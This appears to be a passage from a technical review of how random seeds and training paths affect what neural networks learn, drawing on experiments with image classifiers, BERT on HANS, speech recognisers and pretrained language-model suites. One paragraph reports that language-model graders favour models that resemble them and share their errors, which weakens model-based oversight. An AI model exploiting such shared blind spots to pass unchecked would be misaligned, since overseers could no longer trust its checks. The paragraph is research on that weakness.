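If 80% of runs answer A and 20% answer B on each input in a group, two runs disagree with probability $1 - (0.8^2 + 0.2^2) = 32\%$. If A is correct for 80% of these inputs and B for the rest, a run errs on 20% of the A inputs and 80% of the B inputs, so its error rate is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. If A is correct for only half of them, the error rate rises to $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 50\%$, while the disagreement rate is still 32% because it doesn't depend on the correct answers. If A is always correct, the error rate falls to 20%, below the disagreement rate.

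The equality holds for the group as a whole but not for any input in it, since the error rate on each input is either 20% or 80%. Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed this mismatch. They considered an explanation in which every network gets the easy inputs right and guesses at random on the hard ones. If that were true, error and disagreement would match on each input, but their experiments showed that the two did not match.

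The proof does not explain why ensembles are calibrated, but another experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal suggests a partial answer. They mislabelled some of the training images in one CIFAR-10 class as another class, and trained networks until they fitted every label. On new images from the first class, the networks gave the wrong label about as often as it appeared among that class's training images. A single run thus behaves somewhat like a random draw from the plausible answers, so over many runs, the share that give each answer approximates its probability.

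Real ensembles are only roughly calibrated. Jiang and colleagues show that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed a measure of the ensemble's calibration error. In their experiments, this measure was two to three times smaller for networks trained on different examples than for networks trained on the same examples. The gap was also smaller, at about 1 point compared with 3.

### Kirsch and Gal's objection

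Jiang and colleagues proposed that a developer could use their result to estimate a network's error on new data without labels, by training a second copy and counting disagreements. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular, because the estimate is reliable only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking calibration requires labels that could be used to measure the error directly.

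Calibration also may not carry over to different test data. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both test sets, calibration worsened as they included inputs on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. They add that the theorem applies to any model that outputs probabilities, not just to networks trained from different seeds, because the "disagreement rate" is the model's own predicted error rate.

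Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about circularity and added a caveat to the final version of their paper, but they maintain that calibration seems a safe assumption for in-distribution data. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge that error rose almost linearly with disagreement in their own tests, a relationship that the calibration measures do not explain.

The objection matters less for the study of path dependence. Researchers who compare runs on a standard test already have the labels, so they can check calibration and use the theorem to work out the baseline level of disagreement to expect. They don't need it to estimate an unknown error.

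### Disagreement as evidence of different solutions

Two networks from a calibrated ensemble disagree about as often as each one makes an error, so disagreement at that rate cannot by itself show that the runs found different kinds of solution. Summers and Dinneen's classifiers fit this baseline almost exactly, with 90% accuracy and disagreement on one image in ten.

Suppose that 80% of runs classify each of 100 borderline parcels at the depot from the first section as fragile. This could happen because every run has learned the same rule but draws the border in a slightly different place, so the runs in the minority vary from parcel to parcel. It could also happen because 80% of runs have learned that red means fragile and 20% have learned that light means fragile, so the same runs are in the minority on all 100 parcels. The average disagreement between two runs is 32% in both cases, so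 distinguishing them requires checking whether a run's answer for one parcel predicts its answers for the others.

Jordan's 60,000 runs make it possible to check whether success on one test image is related to success on another. On one difficult image, 36.2% of the networks were right, and on another 60.7% were. If these results were independent, $0.362 \times 0.607 = 21.97\%$ of networks would be right on both, and the actual figure was 21.83%. Of the nearly 50 million possible pairs of test images, only five deviated from independence by more than 2 percentage points. If a fifth of the runs had followed a different rule that reversed the answers to two images, that pair would have deviated by $0.2 \times 0.8 = 16$ points.

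This is good evidence that these runs did not split into sharply different kinds, at least not into kinds that differ on ordinary test images. It is stronger evidence than the nearly equal scores, since two kinds of network could be equally accurate. But a 2-point threshold would miss a kind that made up less than about 2% of runs, or an even split between two kinds whose success rates on each image differed by less than about 28 points.

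Calibration also explains the spread in test scores. For two-class problems, Jordan proved that the variance of the test score between runs should be about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. A classifier with 5% error on 10,000 images should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05/20{,}000} \approx 0.0016$, or 0.16 percentage points. Across 511 two-class tasks he built from CIFAR-10, the formula closely matched the measured spread ($R^2 = 0.996$).

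Writers on ensembles often describe the same facts in stronger terms. A recent review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), summarises Fort and colleagues as finding that different seeds lead to distinct modes separated by high-loss barriers. Fort and colleagues use "mode" to mean a distinct function, and two networks that differ on a few borderline images count as two functions. The barriers are weak evidence of a larger difference, since reordering a network's neurons can create one without changing its predictions. The measured differences in predictions are real but compatible with many slightly different versions of one solution.

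### Disagreement on unfamiliar inputs

Separate runs differ more clearly on out-of-distribution inputs. Fort and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals or vehicles, and gave them photographs of house numbers, which fit none of those classes. They measured how much the networks' predicted probabilities differed using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which was 0.384 for five independent runs and 0.153 for five networks taken from a single run.

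Jordan tested whether accuracy also varies more. He trained 1,000 copies of an 18-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and estimated the standard deviation of true accuracy between seeds on several test sets:

| Test set | Standard deviation between seeds (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a newer set meant to match the original | 0.071 |
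| ObjectNet, a shifted set | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted set of sketches | 0.257 |

On the sketches, the best and worst of 50 runs differ in accuracy by more than a percentage point on average. This difference between the networks is real but small compared with their average error rate of 29% on ordinary ImageNet images. The seeds that did well on one shifted test set were hardly better than the others on another. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch was weakly correlated with accuracy on ImageNet-R ($R^2 = 0.14$), probably because both contain sketches, but had almost no correlation with accuracy on ObjectNet ($R^2 = 0.001$). Chance seems to affect how well a run handles a particular kind of unfamiliar image, and there is no sign that some runs are more robust in general.

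Disagreement between networks sometimes still matches their error when the test data differ from the training data. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of picture (photographs, art, cartoons or sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, the match held approximately for every combination of training and test style except photographs to cartoons, photographs to sketches, and sketches to photographs.

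Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a looser regularity that covers more cases. Earlier work had shown that for many shifts, a network's accuracy on the new data is a linear function of its accuracy on the old data, once both are converted to a scale that stretches out percentages near 0 and 100. Baek and colleagues plotted the agreement between pairs of networks in the same way, using at least 150 networks for most of the eight shifts in their main comparison. Whenever accuracy fell on a line, agreement did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and height.

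For CIFAR-10.1, a set of new images collected to imitate CIFAR-10, the line relating accuracy on the two sets predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on the original will reach about 88% on the new images. The line for agreement, which needs no labels from the new set, gives about 89%. The pattern also held for agreement between networks of different designs and between checkpoints of one run. In those cases agreement does not equal accuracy, so Jiang and colleagues' theorem cannot explain the pattern. The matching slopes appeared only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues did not establish why.

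The pattern partly answers Kirsch and Gal, since one can check without labels whether agreement falls on a line before trusting an estimate. On a shift in satellite images, estimates from the line were off from the true accuracy by 1.3 points on average, while treating agreement itself as the accuracy was off by 9.0. On images of cancer tissue, where neither agreement nor accuracy followed a line, the errors were 5.5 and 6.8 points, respectively.

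On the shifts where a line fits, accuracy on the original data largely determines accuracy on the new data, so chance differences between training runs can have little effect. On the cancer-tissue set, however, networks with the same original accuracy varied widely in their accuracy on the new images, as underspecification predicts. These networks differed in design as well as seed, so the spread cannot all be attributed to the seed.

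### Errors shared by language models from different developers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that commercial language models' mistakes on multiple-choice tests have much in common, even though their developers choose different data, designs and fine-tuning methods, not just different seeds. If small accidents had large effects, one might expect little overlap.

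One similarity score adapts Geirhos and colleagues' error consistency. It counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Suppose two models each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 25% of questions and both choose the same wrong option on another $0.25/9 \approx 2.8\%$. If they give the same answer on 60% of questions, the score is $(0.6 - 0.278)/(1 - 0.278) \approx 0.45$.

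Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy on two difficult question sets. Within each group, they compared each model only with models from other developers, so that copies and descendants of the same model would not inflate the measured similarity. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger in models fine-tuned to follow instructions, and it did not come mainly from the harder questions. Using a different network design did not seem to be enough to avoid the trend.

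Some of this trend may follow from the regularity that Jiang and colleagues explained, which is that calibrated runs of one recipe agree with each other as often as each is right. If two models agree at exactly this rate and each picks one of ten options, the similarity score is 0.31 when both are 50% accurate and 0.47 when both are 90% accurate. The score would therefore rise with accuracy even if nothing else changed, so the rise alone does not establish that better models converge on a single way of answering.

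Looking only at questions that both models get wrong avoids part of this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on those questions. With four options, models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree on a third of them. Agreement was substantially higher for pairs of accurate models, and for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. One explanation is that some wrong options are closer to being right than others, and accurate models prefer them. Errors in the answer key would have a similar effect, since good models would be marked wrong together for giving the correct answer.

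Shared mistakes matter for safety because developers use language models to check other models' work, and a checker that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks will tend to miss them. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the written answers of 39 others without access to the correct solutions. Every grader gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

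Neither comparison shows why the models make the same errors. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, and some learn from one another's output, so their similarity may come from shared training data. It could also mean that very different training procedures lead to similar solutions, which would point to low path dependence. Goel and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from multiple-choice questions, and models that choose the same wrong option may still behave differently when they write freely or act on their own.

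## Repeated supervised training with equal test scores

Two runs that disagree about borderline photographs may still have learned the same rule. Runs with equal test scores that treat a whole class of unfamiliar inputs differently would be stronger evidence of path dependence. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found such a case in supervised training, where a network learns from examples labeled with the correct answers. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the language model BERT on the same task. All of them scored about 84% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one simple kind of unfamiliar sentence ranged from 0% to 66%.

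### The HANS test

The task was natural language inference, in which the network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The training data came from MNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs from several genres of text.

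A network can do well on MNLI with little grasp of grammar, because a premise that contains every word of the hypothesis usually implies it. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 training pairs that support the shortcut of predicting entailment from this overlap and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a network could learn a second shortcut and label such pairs as contradictions.

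They built a stress test called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to detect three shortcuts of this kind, which they call heuristics:

| Heuristic | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise implies any sentence made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor" |
| Subsequence | The premise implies any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not imply "The actor danced" |
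| Constituent | The premise implies any complete grammatical unit in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The artist slept" |

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs, 1,000 from each of 30 templates. For each of the three heuristics, five templates produce pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and five produce pairs where it gives the wrong one, making six categories. A network that relies on the heuristics scores near 100% in the three categories where they work and near 0% in the other three. Guessing would score 50% in all six.

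The first four networks they tested behaved much like this, although all had high MNLI scores. One of them, a copy of BERT, scored 0% on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A reader could easily have concluded that BERT fails on such pairs.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In the later experiment, McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same published BERT weights and added a small final layer, the classifier, which turns BERT's output into one of the three labels. The runs differed only in the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fine-tuning lasted three passes through the data and changed both BERT and the classifier.

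Accuracy on 9,815 held-out MNLI pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% across the 100 copies. All the copies were right on 6,526 pairs and all were wrong on 526, some of which are arguably mislabeled in the dataset. Two copies disagreed on 6.9% of pairs on average, whereas calibrated runs with a 16% error rate would disagree on about 16%, so the copies were unusually alike on ordinary data.

Their scores on HANS were as follows:

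| HANS category | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap gives the right answer | 93% | 98% | 96% |
| Subsequence gives the right answer | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Constituent gives the right answer | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Lexical overlap gives the wrong answer | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subsequence gives the wrong answer | 1% | 14% | 5% |
| Constituent gives the wrong answer | 3% | 24% | 13% |

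Most of the variation is in one category, where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues describe the other five as reasonably consistent, but each category's accuracy is an average over five templates, which can hide variation. In one of these five categories, accuracy ranged from 14% to 70% on a template with pairs such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran".

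The amount of variation also differed between templates in the variable category. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% on subject-object swaps and from 4% to 76% on sentences with an added prepositional phrase, such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors". On passives, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" and "The senators helped the managers", no copy scored above 4%. The data and the shared starting weights were enough to make every copy fail on passives, but they did not determine a copy's accuracy on swaps.

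These differences are too large to come from luck with individual sentences. The average score on the 1,000 swaps was 19%. If each copy had a 19% chance of getting each swap right, independently of the other swaps, the standard deviation between copies would be $\sqrt{0.19 \times 0.81 / 1000} \approx 0.012$, or 1.2 percentage points. The actual standard deviation was 17 points, so a copy that gets one swap right tends to get others right too. Jordan looked for this pattern in his 60,000 image classifiers and found almost none of it.

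However, none of the copies had fully replaced word overlap with a correct rule. Even the best copy got a third of the swaps wrong, when guessing would get half wrong. The copies differed in how strongly they relied on word overlap, rather than dividing into some that learned grammar and others that learned word-matching. Later researchers do divide them into two groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a "generalizing" group that uses some syntax and a "heuristic" group that largely ignores word order, with the difference in their activations concentrated in BERT's later layers. According to *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), loss barriers separate the two groups.

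McCoy and colleagues suggest that the error landscape has many equally attractive low points, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. To reduce this variation, they propose a network design with a stronger inductive bias, or training data that cover more kinds of sentence, so that fewer solutions fit. They also point out that children hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars.

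### Earlier experiments on artificial tasks

Three studies from 2018 had already found large differences between seeds in small networks trained from random weights. Their training sets were artificial and designed to leave open which rule the networks should learn.

Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained 50 networks to rewrite strings of symbols. Each of 40 input symbols had its own set of output symbols, and the network had to replace it with three from that set. The training strings were 5 to 10 symbols long and contained no repeated symbols. All 50 networks scored above 99.7% on new strings of the same kind. Accuracy ranged from 0.15% to 97.6% on strings of 11 to 15 symbols, and from 45.7% to 99.85% on strings with repeated symbols.

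No run learned the general rule, which would have worked on every string. The run with the best score on long strings had the worst score on repeated symbols, and the two scores correlated at −0.71 across all 50 runs. The seed seems to have affected whether the network came to depend on the length of the training strings or on their lack of repeats, both of which were accidental features.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions. A network could turn "My walrus can giggle" into "Can my walrus giggle?" by moving either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", only moving the main verb's auxiliary gives the correct question, "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" The training data included no questions of this kind. The researchers tested six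 network designs on two artificial versions of English, with 100 different starting points for each combination, and scored only the first word of each question because few networks got the whole question right.

How much the starting point mattered depended on the design. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) almost always moved the first auxiliary, while a GRU with attention, which lets the network look back at earlier steps of the input, usually moved the main verb's auxiliary. For many designs, accuracy varied considerably between starting points. Most networks of one type scored low, but one was nearly perfect. All six designs were more likely to move the main auxiliary when trained on a version of English in which auxiliaries agreed with their subjects ("does" or "do"), which gives a clue to the structure of the sentence.

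Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018) trained 50,000 networks in *Memorize or generalize?*. Each network memorised eight functions that turn one three-digit binary string into another, then learned to apply two of them in a row. For example, if $g$ turns 000 into 010 and $c$ turns 010 into 101, then applying $g$ and then $c$ to 000 gives 101. The test used combinations of functions that the network had practised, on inputs held out of that practice. Only 0.75% of the networks got more than 90% of these right, and average accuracy was 19.6%.

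Liška and colleagues then took one of the most successful sets of starting weights and one of the least successful and trained 1,000 new networks from each. The two groups had much the same spread of results, so the starting weights had little effect on the chance of success. They attribute the differences in success to the random order of tasks and weight updates. Summers and Dinneen had found that every source of chance produced about the same spread in overall accuracy, but the sources can differ in how much they affect which solution a network learns, at least in this task.

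### Image, medical and language models

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in networks closer to practical use. They trained each network several times with small changes, usually only to the seed, and confirmed that the standard test scores were nearly equal before running stress tests. They then checked whether the stress-test scores varied widely, whether the standard scores predicted them, and whether the differences between networks were systematic or noise.

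For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from scratch on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, from one pretrained checkpoint. The stress tests included distorted versions of the ImageNet photographs and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in percentage points:

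| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread in accuracy between copies was more than ten times larger on some distorted images than on ordinary ones, and accuracy on ordinary images did not predict which copies would do well on the distorted ones. The evidence from ObjectNet is less striking. Two ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images and only 16.0% of ordinary ones, but the error rate also rose, from 24.1% to 74.1%. Disagreement was about two-thirds of the error rate in both cases, so its increase does not show that the copies used different rules. Better evidence is that accuracy on ObjectNet varied more between copies than random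 errors would explain ($p = 0.002$), while the variation on ordinary images was consistent with random errors ($p = 0.20$). However, the standard deviation on ObjectNet was 0.2 points, which is small in practice.

The medical examples used fewer runs. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The match between confidence and accuracy was almost equally good in two of the copies on the four familiar camera types but differed markedly on the fifth. D'Amour and colleagues also compared the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition classifier on four skin types. The variation between copies was larger than chance would explain for only one type ($p = 0.03$), and they call these results exploratory.

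The third medical example was a network that predicts kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. The researchers trained 15 networks, using five seeds for each of three designs. A network's predictions might depend on a patient's condition or on hospital routine, since doctors often order extra blood tests at unusual hours for patients who worry them. The researchers therefore shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The networks' scores fell and varied more. For two networks that differed only in seed, most of the decisions that changed in one did not change in the other.

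For language, they pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard MNLI test, but their HANS scores varied again. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.07, so picking the network with the best MNLI score would not have helped find one that did well on HANS.

The researchers also tested for gender stereotypes. In one task, the network rates how similar two sentences are, and they checked whether it rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They did this for many professions and correlated the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across networks that were all good at the task itself. On a second task, identifying which person a pronoun refers to, it ranged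 from 0.26 to 0.51. Earlier research on that task had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 between different types of model, so changing the seed made about as much difference as changing the type of model.

### A speech recogniser in 2026

Newer and larger models can show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which combines a speech encoder with a language model, to transcribe English. They trained it with six seeds on 460 hours of LibriSpeech, which consists of clear recordings of people reading aloud. They then measured the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

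The six runs differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out LibriSpeech recordings but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest error on Common Voice. A run picked at random would be the worst on Common Voice one time in six, so this doesn't show that good in-domain scores lead to bad ones elsewhere. But the usual practice of choosing the run with the lowest in-domain error can select the one that does worst on other recordings.

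The researchers checked several other explanations:

- **Failed runs.** All six runs did well on LibriSpeech, and a statistical test found no outlier on Common Voice. Harder recordings tend to produce more variation, but this explains only part of the difference. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.1% of the average error rate on easy LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on hard ones and 18.6% on Common Voice.
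- **Evaluation noise.** A small test set can exaggerate differences between runs. They enlarged their set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, which made the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings nine times smaller. The variation between seeds in their measure of inequality between accents hardly changed, from 1.273 to 1.219.
- **Dropout.** They retrained four seeds with dropout switched off. Between 78% and 96% of the variation remained, depending on the measure.
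- **Starting weights.** These were identical in every run, so they cannot explain the variation.

The order of the training data is therefore probably the main cause. Ginjala and colleagues don't claim it is the only one, because they did not force the GPUs to round the same way each time.

The seed also affected which speakers the system served badly. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any group, and their error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs, while the usual error bar for a single run was 1.76 points wide. The researchers also varied how strongly the system compresses the audio. In a balanced comparison, the seed explained 85% of the variation in the gap between ethnic groups and compression explained 8%. Compression explained most of the variation in the age and gender gaps.

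Training on 960 hours that included more varied recordings reduced the effect but did not remove it. The seed produced more variation than compression on 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because seed variance had risen between 100 and 460 hours of clear speech. Three passes through the 460 hours also gave more variation than one. A larger model in the same family, with 8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a range of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

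### Seed variance as a noise floor

Anyone who compares two training methods needs to know how much the score changes when the method stays the same. This spread is a *noise floor*, and a single-run difference smaller than it is weak evidence that one method is better. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured it only after several weeks of trying to improve a model. They were fine-tuning a Qwen model with 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek, and had built several versions of the training data and compared their scores on 1,000 Greek questions. Then they trained one version three times with different seeds:

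| Seed | Average score | Logic score | Left out the requested answer line | Share of Greek in reasoning | Typical length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% | 1.00 | 132 words |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% | 1.00 | 148 words |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% | 1.00 | 152 words |

The 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that the researchers had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. The error bar usually reported, here about 3.4 points either way, would not have revealed the problem because it covers only the choice of test questions. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, they would have needed about 11 runs of each version to reliably detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 runs to detect one of 3.2 points. That standard deviation is itself a rough estimate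 from three runs, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Smaller projects have had similar results. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that its model improved steadily as training data was added, by the equivalent of 14 of 1,000 test items, and that one of the steps was statistically significant. When the experiment was repeated with three new seeds, the average results for the four data sizes differed by a single item. In *Seeds Before Objectives*, Batra, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested several plausible improvements to speech recognition for Garhwali, a Himalayan language, with five seeds each. Neither of two modified training objectives beat the standard one, and training on Hindi first did not help. Varying the speed of the recordings gave a small gain that largely held up.

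The Greek experiment also shows that seed variance depends on the property measured. All three runs reasoned in Greek, which the original model had never done in 1,000 attempts, and their reasoning was similar in length. The training examples consistently showed Greek reasoning, so every run learned it, just as Feng and colleagues' models nearly always learned a phrase tied to an explicit marker. The share of Greek reasoning was 1.00, the maximum, which limits how much it could vary, but length had no such limit. How often the runs followed the requested answer format varied even more than accuracy.

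### The shared starting point

Most of these fine-tuning experiments began from a single pretrained model. McCoy and colleagues started every run from the same BERT weights, and the speech and Greek experiments each reused one published model for all their seeds. These experiments measure the effect of chance during fine-tuning from one starting point, which may be very different from its effect over the whole of training.

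Variation is probably larger when pretraining is repeated too. McCoy and colleagues expected this for BERT, and D'Amour and colleagues found systematic differences between their five pretrained versions. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) fine-tuned 278 small models that differed only in their pretraining seed and found a sevenfold spread in accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. The fine-tuning seed mattered far less.

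Using a single starting point can also make fine-tuning look more or less random than it usually is. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their models with 14 seeds each, only those on the boundary between good and poor results were sensitive to the fine-tuning seed. The published BERT may be on that boundary for subject-object swaps, and a hundred fine-tuned copies of a different BERT might have agreed with one another much more.

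## Language models pretrained many times

Measuring the effect of chance on pretraining requires repeating the pretraining, which takes a lot of computation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) needed 4.5 days on 16 of Google's AI chips for a single run of the smaller version of BERT, which is tiny by current standards. A few groups have still trained the same language model many times, and most have released the results for others to study.

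### The main suites of runs

Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, each with its own starting weights and data order. They released all 25, along with 28 earlier checkpoints for each of five copies. In the same year, researchers at Stanford University trained ten copies of GPT-2, five seeds at each of two sizes. BERT learns to fill in missing tokens, whereas GPT-2 learns to predict the next token, as current chatbots do. According to *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), each Stanford run lasted 400,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or about 200 billion tokens per run.

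Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained the largest of these models, ten with 7 billion parameters (weights) each. They varied only the starting weights and kept the data order fixed. They have not released the models, so outsiders cannot run new tests on them.

Van der Wal and colleagues built the PolyPythias suite by extending Pythia, a family of models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English text. Pythia had one run at each size, and they added nine more at each of the five smallest sizes, for a total of 50. Each run has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced at the start and then one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. Most research on repeated pretraining now uses this suite because outsiders can follow every run from beginning to end.

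Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, released 20 models with a billion parameters each. Ten differ only in their starting weights, and the other ten differ only in data order.

| Suite | Parameters | Runs | What differs between runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs, by Sellam and colleagues | about 110 million | 25 | Starting weights and data order | 29 for five runs, 1 for the others |
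| Stanford's GPT-2 runs | about 120 and 350 million | 5 at each size | The seed | about 600 |
| Madaan and colleagues | 7 billion | 10 | Starting weights | 21, unreleased |
| PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 at each size | Starting weights and data order | 154 |
| Heineman and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 | Starting weights in ten, data order in ten | about 160 |

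Another suite, *DataDecide* (2025), covers many more kinds of training data but has fewer seeds. It includes three training runs of a billion-parameter model on each of 25 mixtures of text.

### The effect of BERT's pretraining seed

Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each of their 25 copies five times on several language tasks to separate chance in pretraining from chance in fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same copy gave the same answer on 93.6% of ordinary MNLI sentence pairs, compared with 90.1% for two models from different copies. On the HANS pairs where word-matching shortcuts give the wrong answer, agreement was 88.3% for models from the same copy and 81.9% for models from different copies.

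Changing the pretraining seed raised disagreement by about half on both tests, from 6.4% to 9.9% on MNLI and from 11.7% to 18.1% on HANS. Accuracy on the HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds. McCoy and colleagues' hundred copies all started from one pretrained BERT, so they show none of the variation that comes from pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues also tested for gender bias with a pronoun task similar to D'Amour and colleagues', using sentences such as "The engineer told the client that she had finished the drawings". For each pretrained copy, they froze BERT's weights and trained five small classifiers on top, then correlated the classifiers' answers for 60 occupations with the share of women in each occupation.

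Accuracy was similar across copies, at 62.6% with a margin of 1.2 points, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. To check whether the classifiers caused this spread, the researchers averaged the five scores for each copy. These averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. Averages of five scores drawn at random from all the copies had a standard deviation of only 0.05, so pretraining caused most of the spread.

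A follow-up with 25 classifiers for each of five copies gave less clear results. Four of the copies looked more alike than before. The fifth still differed, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.37 for one of the others ($p = 0.009$), but the researchers chose that copy for the test because it looked different.

Van der Wal and colleagues also found large differences between seeds on gender-bias tests, but they doubt that the models' biases differed that much. They suspect that the benchmarks exaggerated the differences, since benchmarks can be small and contain badly written items. The occupation test may have the same problem, because its 720 sentences include only 12 for each occupation. Two copies may differ consistently on these sentences without differing in gender bias generally. Sellam and colleagues' checks rule out the classifiers as the main source of the spread, but showing that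 some copies are more biased would require a second, independent test of bias that ranked the copies in the same order.

### Accuracy and agreement in PolyPythias

Van der Wal and colleagues tested their models on eight sets of questions. No model did better than chance on four of them. The other four cover school science, everyday physics and predicting the last word of a passage. Larger models did better on these, and models of the same size trained with different seeds scored about the same, apart from two runs at the largest size.

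The runs agreed less well on individual questions. Cohen's kappa between each run and the original Pythia run of the same size peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training.

At step 1,000 the models had only just begun to give non-random answers, and van der Wal and colleagues suggest that all of them first settled on the same wrong default. The early peak therefore probably doesn't mean that the runs had learned the same facts and later forgot them. The later figure is more informative. On questions with four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same option about 62.5% of the time, if each run spreads its choices evenly over the options. Calibrated runs agree with each other as often as each is right, so calibrated runs that answer 62.5% of the questions correctly would agree this often. Runs with the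 same kappa but lower accuracy agree more than calibrated runs would, and runs with higher accuracy agree less. "Moderate" agreement is therefore not in itself a sign that the runs learned different things.

Van der Wal and colleagues also computed kappa between each run's final answers and its answers at earlier checkpoints. It reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000, and then climbed until the end. At step 10,000, a run's answers agreed with its own final answers no more than another run's final answers did. After that, each run moved closer to its own final answers but no closer to the other runs. Some of the climb is inevitable, since the last checkpoints are nearly the final model. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if runs diverge early and settle their individual answers over the 93% of training after step 10,000.

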